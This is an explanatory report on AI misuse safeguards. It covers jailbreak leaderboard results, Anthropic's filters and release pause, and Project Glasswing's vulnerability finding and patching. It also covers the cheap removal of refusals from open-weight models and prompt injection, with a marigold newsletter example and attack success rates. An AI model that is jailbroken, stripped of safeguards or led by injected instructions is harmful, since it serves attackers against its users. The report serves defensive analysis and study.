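Leaving 3,900 testers without approval is also a drawback. They would probably include students, hobbyists and small firms, who may do useful security work but have few credentials. Identity checks also collect sensitive information and give the company, and any government it consults, more say over who gets the best tools. In June, a reliable nationality check would have let Americans keep their access. But the order would then have disrupted far fewer customers, which would have made it easier to exclude foreigners for a long time.

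A company can also supply context by restricting what the product does instead of who can use it. According to Anthropic, its Claude Security tool runs on Mythos 5.1, the September successor to Mythos 5, but is available to all enterprise customers. It scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. A thief could learn something from the list of vulnerabilities, but would get much less help than from open access to the model.

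### How other companies' safeguards compare

An attacker blocked by Fable 5's safeguards can try another company's model. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. The harmful requests covered biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The team called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of these areas.

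| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal. The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. For the two strongest models, a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,000 to find by this method.

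The gap seems to reflect how much each company has invested in safeguards. Timm and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been improving layered defences for more than a year, and that other developers could copy methods that are already public. A more capable model isn't automatically harder to jailbreak, as Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that scores on capability tests explain less than a tenth of the variation in resistance.

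*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, describes the test as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often the most powerful. The UK testers' quick progress against Fable 5 suggests how much this matters, although they worked on a different set of tasks. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI had found serious weaknesses in earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models and helped both companies address them. Their newer safeguards may have been better prepared for the kinds of attack that FAR.AI tends to use. That could explain some of the difference between 385 successes and none, but hardly all of it.

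An attacker who needs help that all four models can give will presumably use whichever is easiest to break. Fable 5's filters add little protection against that attacker while Grok 4.5 is available. They matter much more for work that only Fable 5's underlying model can do, such as writing difficult exploits, which is the work Anthropic most wants to block.

### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the pause in releases

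When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it loosened one rule to let anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. The filters still block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic explains that people who have the source code are more often defenders, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The type of code in a request therefore gives a little evidence about whether the user is a defender, though anyone can read the source code of open-source software.

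The new filters also interrupted defensive coding much less than Fable 5's had, though more than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. They resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as the old ones. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions the testers did get one, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. Even so, its filters and monitoring can only detect the part of an attack that passes through its own products.

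Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Three weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic is thus letting the filters around its models limit what it offers the public. The pause also affects people with no interest in hacking or biology; at Fable 5's launch, more than 95% of sessions never triggered a filter.

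## Project Glasswing: repairing software before attackers use AI on it

Fable 5's filters made it harder for attackers to get help from one company's model. Repairing the software they target protects it from attackers using any model, including one without filters. Anthropic began doing this on a large scale in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. Selected organisations used its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix vulnerabilities before the company offered a similar model to the public.

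### An early warning

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's developers. The model found thousands, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, went unnoticed for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

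Anthropic concluded that its safeguards weren't good enough to release the model publicly. On 7 April it announced that it would give access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Although the tests had not shown that the model was safe, they were useful because software makers learned about specific flaws in their products and learned that attackers might soon have a tool that could find more.

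Software makers got little notice. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such a model. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later, only 63 days after the announcement. Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Fable 5's filters blocked most of the dangerous work, so the more serious deadline was probably the arrival of an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

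Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teams to give this kind of early warning, but doubted that developers would look hard for dangers they couldn't remove. Anthropic did look, but a developer can also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck wondered whether Glasswing was mostly marketing.

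An outside test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helps answer him. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. That version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

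The simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring, so AISI could not tell how the model would do against a well-protected company. A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% risk of detection, an attacker would get through all of them unnoticed only about 19% of the time. (The 5% is invented, and a skilled attacker might do better.)

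### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The Firefox browser is the best example of how the project was meant to work. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla controls the code, has developers who know it well, and can send updates automatically to most users, so it could find, fix and distribute repairs without waiting for another organisation. Prompt updates still matter, because Mythos 5 later proved very good at turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits.

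Another partner, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. In October Anthropic said partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

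Outsiders can't check these totals. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's public record. Some of the 129,000 flaws found may also still be unrepaired. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained about the lack of detail in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none had led to a patch, and he objected to Anthropic's asking readers to trust it.

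Anthropic publishes more about its work on open-source software, which maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
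| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

So maintainers are known to have patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower number, 217, because it counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's separate public ledger.

The outside firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, but that rate overstates how useful the reports are. It includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received reports that no outside firm had checked. VulnCheck found that the maintainers had decided 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed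 six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. One project is a small sample, but it shows that maintainers can put a lot of work into reports that turn out to be of little use.

### From discovery to an installed patch

In May Anthropic described a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that could forge certificates, the digital documents that browsers and other programs use to check a website's identity. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to make a fake bank website look genuine. A flaw like this normally goes through four more stages after discovery:

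1. **Checking.** Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. This is the first long queue. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviewed on 8 October. By 2 November there were roughly 9,000 more candidates, but reviewers had got through only a few hundred more.
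2. **Repair.** The maintainers write and test a patch. For a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview this took two weeks on average, according to Anthropic's May update, but that average can only include flaws that someone had already fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.
3. **Release.** The maintainers publish the new version. wolfSSL had done this by 22 May. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before giving the technical details, so that users have time to update. But attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what changed.
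4. **Installation.** wolfSSL is a component of other products. The maker of a router, for example, has to put the new version into its own software, and then the router's owner has to install that update.

Anthropic's dashboard stops at the third stage, and the company warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. For a component in billions of devices, installation could easily take longer than all the earlier stages, and some devices will never get the patch.

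### The argument for resilience

Glasswing resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a year earlier in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt a new technology and reorganise their work around it. They want governments and companies to use that time to build resilience, which means preparing so that failures and attacks do less damage. As in their earlier essay, they would place the main defences against misuse outside the model.

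They criticise the alternative, nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in few hands. They argue that this gets harder as knowledge spreads and the cost of building a given model falls. Nonproliferation is also fragile, because one leaked model can undo years of restriction, and the failure of one model does more damage when there are only a few. Resilience doesn't depend on knowing who has which model. In computer security, they expected AI to favour defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. They recommended early warning, incident reporting, and encouraging software developers to use AI. They also wanted AI to be widely available for defence, including through open models.

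Mozilla's results support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about defenders searching first. But the partners had a head start only because Anthropic restricted the model and everyone else had to wait. So a temporary restriction can help build resilience, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a permanent one would fail.

Slow adoption also looks less reassuring here, though the essay treats it mainly as a source of safety. A criminal group can start using a new model in an afternoon, but a patch for a million machines protects each one only after its owner, or the company that manages it, installs the patch.

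### Objections to relying on repairs

Finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. In the two months before 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws to its total, while VulnCheck counted only 15 more entries marked as fixed in the ledger. The delay also wastes effort. VulnCheck found that the number of flaws marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to well over 1,600, and argues that the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

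The backlog is partly organisational, though. Business customers who used Anthropic's code-scanning tool, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. Anthropic also expects developers to catch more flaws before release, which would eventually shrink the backlog. AI can write patches too, but The Hacker News notes that these can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them.

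Old equipment is harder to protect. A hospital scanner or factory controller may run for decades after its manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, so finding a flaw in it does not lead to a repair. The owner can replace it, disconnect it from the internet or restrict who can reach it. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on a particular patch, such as safer default settings, a second login step and detailed logs. These measures support resilience, but they need staff and money that a small hospital may not have.

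Another problem is who gets access. All the named launch partners were based in the United States. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says they included power, water and healthcare companies, and repeats a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

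People without access still benefit from repairs to shared software, so a hospital in Kenya that runs Linux gets the same Linux patch as a bank in New York. But people in the project might never look at a program that only the Kenyan health service uses. Wider access would help, and in October Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access with progressively fewer safeguards. In one test of 50 attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the filters blocked every task for users without approval, 46 for users with defensive access, and none for users approved to carry out authorised attacks. A security team could therefore get substantial help if Anthropic approved it.

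### Who pays for the repairs

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Recipients can spend the credits only on Anthropic's models, so money to pay maintainers would have to come from the much smaller cash donations or other funds. The company also pays six outside firms to check its findings. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million fund for open-source software.

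People who did not build the model have to do much of the remaining work. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers had gone out without outside review, some because the maintainers had asked for them that way. The new OSS Scanner is designed to send unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and intends the service for those that can keep up.

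A commenter on Schneier's post repeats another blogger's suspicion that reporting flaws without sending patches looks like pressure to pay for protection. That seems unfair, because the scans are free and an unreviewed AI patch could add to a maintainer's work. Still, Anthropic sells a tool for repairing flaws that its models and similar ones have made easier to find.

AI did not create these flaws. Someone would have had to fix them eventually, and it's better to know about them before a criminal does. This argument is more convincing for a company that made money from the faulty software than for a volunteer who gave it away and now has hundreds of reports to read because AI made them easy to produce. AI companies earn money from these models, so they have a good reason to pay for more of the checking and repair, as well as the search.

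### Whether defenders or attackers have gained

Attackers are known to have used few of the flaws that Anthropic found. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company and knew of attacks using two of them, one in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, and one in the file-sharing program Rejetto HFS. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) had reported in July that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws found by AI. A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was so far helping vulnerability researchers more than attackers.

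VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But it could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws in time, and attackers never use most published vulnerabilities anyway. The count also includes only flaws that Anthropic found. A different flaw that a criminal discovered with AI and kept secret would not be among the 442, so the count can't show how much AI has helped attackers.

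The flaws AI finds are often serious. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of them let an attacker remotely run programs on someone else's machine. The number of vulnerabilities published each month also doubled in 2026, so defenders have more patches to install.

Many organisations were already behind on repairs. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. A firm can patch most flaws promptly and still have a percentage this high, because quickly repaired flaws drop out of the count while neglected ones accumulate. For example, a firm that learns of 100 serious flaws a month, fixes 90 within a week and never fixes the other 10 would have about 380 open flaws after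 three years, with about 330 of them (87%) older than 90 days. An attacker could still try to exploit those old flaws, even though the firm repairs most flaws within a week.

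## Downloadable models: when the developer can no longer monitor use

Claude runs only on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so Anthropic can retrain a filter, ban an account or switch a model off for everyone, as it did in June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, which anyone can then download, run and modify.

### What the developer gives up

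*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people have access to an open model, they can change it more freely, and they can run it on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw it after release and mostly can't see how people use it. A company that hosts open models for customers may still monitor how they are used, but nobody monitors a copy on a private computer.

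Classifiers like those around Claude Fable 5 are separate programs, so someone who downloads a model can run it without them. Trained refusals are part of the model, but other people can remove them with further training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that release is irreversible. If someone later finds a serious jailbreak, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies still work.

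This openness also has benefits. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company, and no company can withdraw or alter a model that the hospital relies on. Some safety research needs access to the parameters.

### Attackers who can write code or have a small budget

In an essay, Narayanan and colleagues call alignment "pointless against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget". A government that wants to find software flaws can train its own model. A scammer or terrorist group can't, but it can pay someone to train the refusals out of an open model, or download an already modified one. Even a complete ban on new open models would do little against scams and disinformation, because existing models are good enough for both. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that society has to prepare for a world with unaligned models by defending what attackers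 target, such as social media and software.

Users can remove a downloadable model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss that almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its other abilities. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a much stronger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about $1,200.

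Retraining can remove the safeguards of closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting open models partly because researchers had removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through a retraining service that OpenAI offered its customers. However, a company that sells retraining can inspect the customer's data and withdraw the retrained model.

The point about existing models is weaker for harder attacks. An old open model can write a fake news story, but it can't build a browser exploit that only the best models of 2026 can build. Each stronger release adds to what unaligned models can do, so the size of that increase matters.

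### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar also wrote, with 22 others, proposes a six-step method for estimating that addition. The baseline can be older technology or a closed model. The table gives the paper's early 2024 analysis of two examples.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without their consent |
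|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Criminals or states look for ways into a system | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have search tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, pay for reports and layer their protection | Platforms remove known images, but the software is widespread |
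| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images and documented harm to victims |
| 5. Ease of defending | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Models run on a phone, so recall is not feasible; removing images and specially adapted models is |
| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better tools and use them | Released models will stay in use even if later ones are safer |

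Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for intimate images. Part of the difference is in how much protection a closed model offers. A closed developer can block many requests for sexual images, and users of an open model can easily remove that block. But a closed developer would struggle to tell a criminal's search for flaws from a defender's, so releasing the model removes less protection.

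When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of them incomplete. Those six hadn't shown an added risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still found that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools. The six-step method doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

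### What has changed since 2024

The low rating for flaw-finding depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. Project Glasswing gave some defenders a short head start in April 2026. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. According to Vonk's summary, the model built a complete exploit for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

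Groups other than Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also found the model skilled at cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model.

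The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also cites public reports of real attacks, in which someone breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These reports alone don't establish marginal risk, since the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

Other open models looked less dangerous. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a July test by the American and British AI institutes in which the open model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. The 2024 rating may therefore have held for most open models until the middle of 2026, but it is hard to defend for GLM-5.3. However, the rating covered finding flaws, while much of the new evidence is about exploiting them. Kapoor and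 colleagues had warned against treating different cyber threats as one.

For intimate images, the reasons given in 2024 still apply. Nobody can withdraw the models that people were already using, so a safer new model doesn't protect victims from the old ones. A new model that is no better at making such images would now add little marginal risk. Low marginal risk can therefore mean that existing models already cause the harm, which is as serious as before.

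### Testing the worst version that others could make

The same loss of control is also the basis for the opposing case. The model is the only safeguard that an open-weight developer controls, and only until release. After that, the developer can't correct mistakes in the copies people have downloaded. On this view, work on the model matters most when its weights will be released, and testing has to cover what attackers could turn the model into as well as the version the company plans to publish.

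OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. Could an attacker retrain the model to reach "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm? And would the release significantly advance what open models could do in biology?

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but can't build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology with web browsing and another on hacking challenges. The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could browse. But it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold, on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point. The hacking version barely improved, and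 neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

On most biology tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly so. OpenAI concluded that the added risk was small and released the model. The comparison was slightly biased against gpt-oss, because the team retrained only that model, and the others would presumably also have scored higher after retraining. But the team used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, so a later attacker might make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did.

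Wallace and colleagues also warn that small marginal risks can compound, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well. Suppose each new open model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the last one did. Every developer could call its own release a small step, but after ten releases the probability would be about 2.6 times as high.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. It can enforce this limit on its own service, but not on downloaded copies. Judging from Anthropic's results a month later, the delay achieved little. Worst-case testing protects people only if the developer is willing to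 change the model or withhold it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so a little retraining can bring it out again. If the developer removes the relevant documents before training, the model never learns what they contain. Narayanan and colleagues conceded that such early changes might be more robust than later alignment, but might also limit legitimate uses.

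*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% to 9% of the total. The resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects, but still did poorly on questions related to biological threats after 10,000 steps of retraining on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

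That is a large improvement, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 10,000 steps of retraining cost only about $50 in computing. The text for retraining is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that their retraining dataset, together with its related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make. To assemble something similar, an attacker would need some of the expertise they hoped to get from the model.

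Maiwald and colleagues also filtered the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but retraining on the missing sequences restored this ability. Retraining even the largest model cost no more than about $80 in computing.

Newer methods make filtering harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good with medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as a thirtyfold cut in computing power. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out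 medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during training. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore it as after filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, which nobody has tested, the $50 run would cost $1,000, which a criminal group with enough suitable text could still afford.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A second safeguard reduced this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both retraining and supplied passages. Partial filtering may do even less. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear drop in its biology scores.

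Filtering training data is least promising for hacking, where open models have recently advanced most. Defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether filtering can separate what each needs as an unresolved question. For biology, a developer can remove specialised material with less harm to ordinary users, and probably should because filtering costs so little, even though a determined group could reverse its effects.

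### The dispute in late 2026

The best open models are now months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in May 2026. On cybersecurity, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI, also on cybersecurity, estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. *How far behind are open models* finds a larger gap on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months), which developers can more easily prepare for.

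Companies also use open models for routine work. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses them for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company pays a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common such use is.

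The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs want the United States to build competitive open models and find out where Chinese ones are in use. This could reduce dependence on China and the danger of hidden flaws in Chinese models, but it would do much less to prevent misuse. The report warns that people can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, but they could do the same to an equally capable American open model. Foreign criminals can also download Chinese models regardless of which models American companies use.

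People who focus on misuse disagree about whether developers should release models for download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who argues that open release also helps defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His argument is stronger for a model that can build exploits by itself than for the models Airbnb uses to summarise support calls.

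## Assistants that read untrusted text: testing the product as well as the model

The models Airbnb uses to summarise support cases read text written by strangers. Many AI assistants now do the same with email, web pages and shared files. Whoever wrote the text can try to give the assistant instructions, so an honest user with a well-trained model can still be harmed.

### How prompt injection works

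Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise the day's email. One email, a gardening club's newsletter, ends with an instruction for AI assistants to mention marigolds in every summary. A good assistant ignores the instruction or points it out to her, but one that is fooled mentions marigolds in her summary.

In a prompt injection attack, an AI system follows instructions hidden in text it reads, as if its user had given them. Willison describes it as an attack on applications built on top of language models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scammer whose email makes an assistant show its user a malicious link.

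An ordinary email program displays a message without following instructions in it, because it keeps its commands separate from the data it handles. A language model receives the company's standing instructions, Maria's request and the newsletter as one stretch of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give Maria's words priority, but this training sometimes fails. The model also cannot ignore every instruction in an email, because Maria may want it to follow one, as when she says "do what Anna asks in her last message".

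An assistant can leak private information only if the model is confused and the assistant has both access to private data and a way to send it out. An assistant that reads only newsletters has no private data to leak. One that reads Maria's whole mailbox but can't send messages or contact other websites can write her a bad summary, but it can't pass her emails to a stranger. Testing the model alone therefore can't show how much damage an injection would do. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that using a model to summarise patient records is much riskier than using the same model to help with creative writing.

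### What training has achieved

Developers have made models much harder to fool. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives results from July for a benchmark in which an attacker had up to 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
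| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Opus 4.8, released two months before Opus 5, had a rate of 5.5%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September Anthropic reported that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was its most robust yet on an external benchmark of this kind.

The improvement is even clearer for assistants that operate a web browser. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's tests of two models from early 2026. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80.41% of cases and against Mythos Preview in 0.68%, or 1 case in 148. Safeguards lowered Opus 4.6's rate to 7.43%. The newer model without safeguards therefore did better than the older one with them, which is strong evidence that work on the model can help a great deal here.

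The same model can resist attacks in one product and be vulnerable in another, so a good test result for one product may not warn a company about weaknesses in the other. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

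### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for one strong attack on that older model. For ten attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, which is fairly close to the measured 33.6%. For 100 attempts, it gives 99%, but the measured rate was only 63%.

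The formula overshoots because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If half of all tasks were immune and attacks on the other half succeeded 9.4% of the time, the average would still be 4.7%, but even 100 attempts would succeed on only about half the tasks. However, the formula also ignores that attackers can improve their chances by learning from each failure. It is therefore best used to warn that repeated attempts raise the risk, not to forecast by how much.

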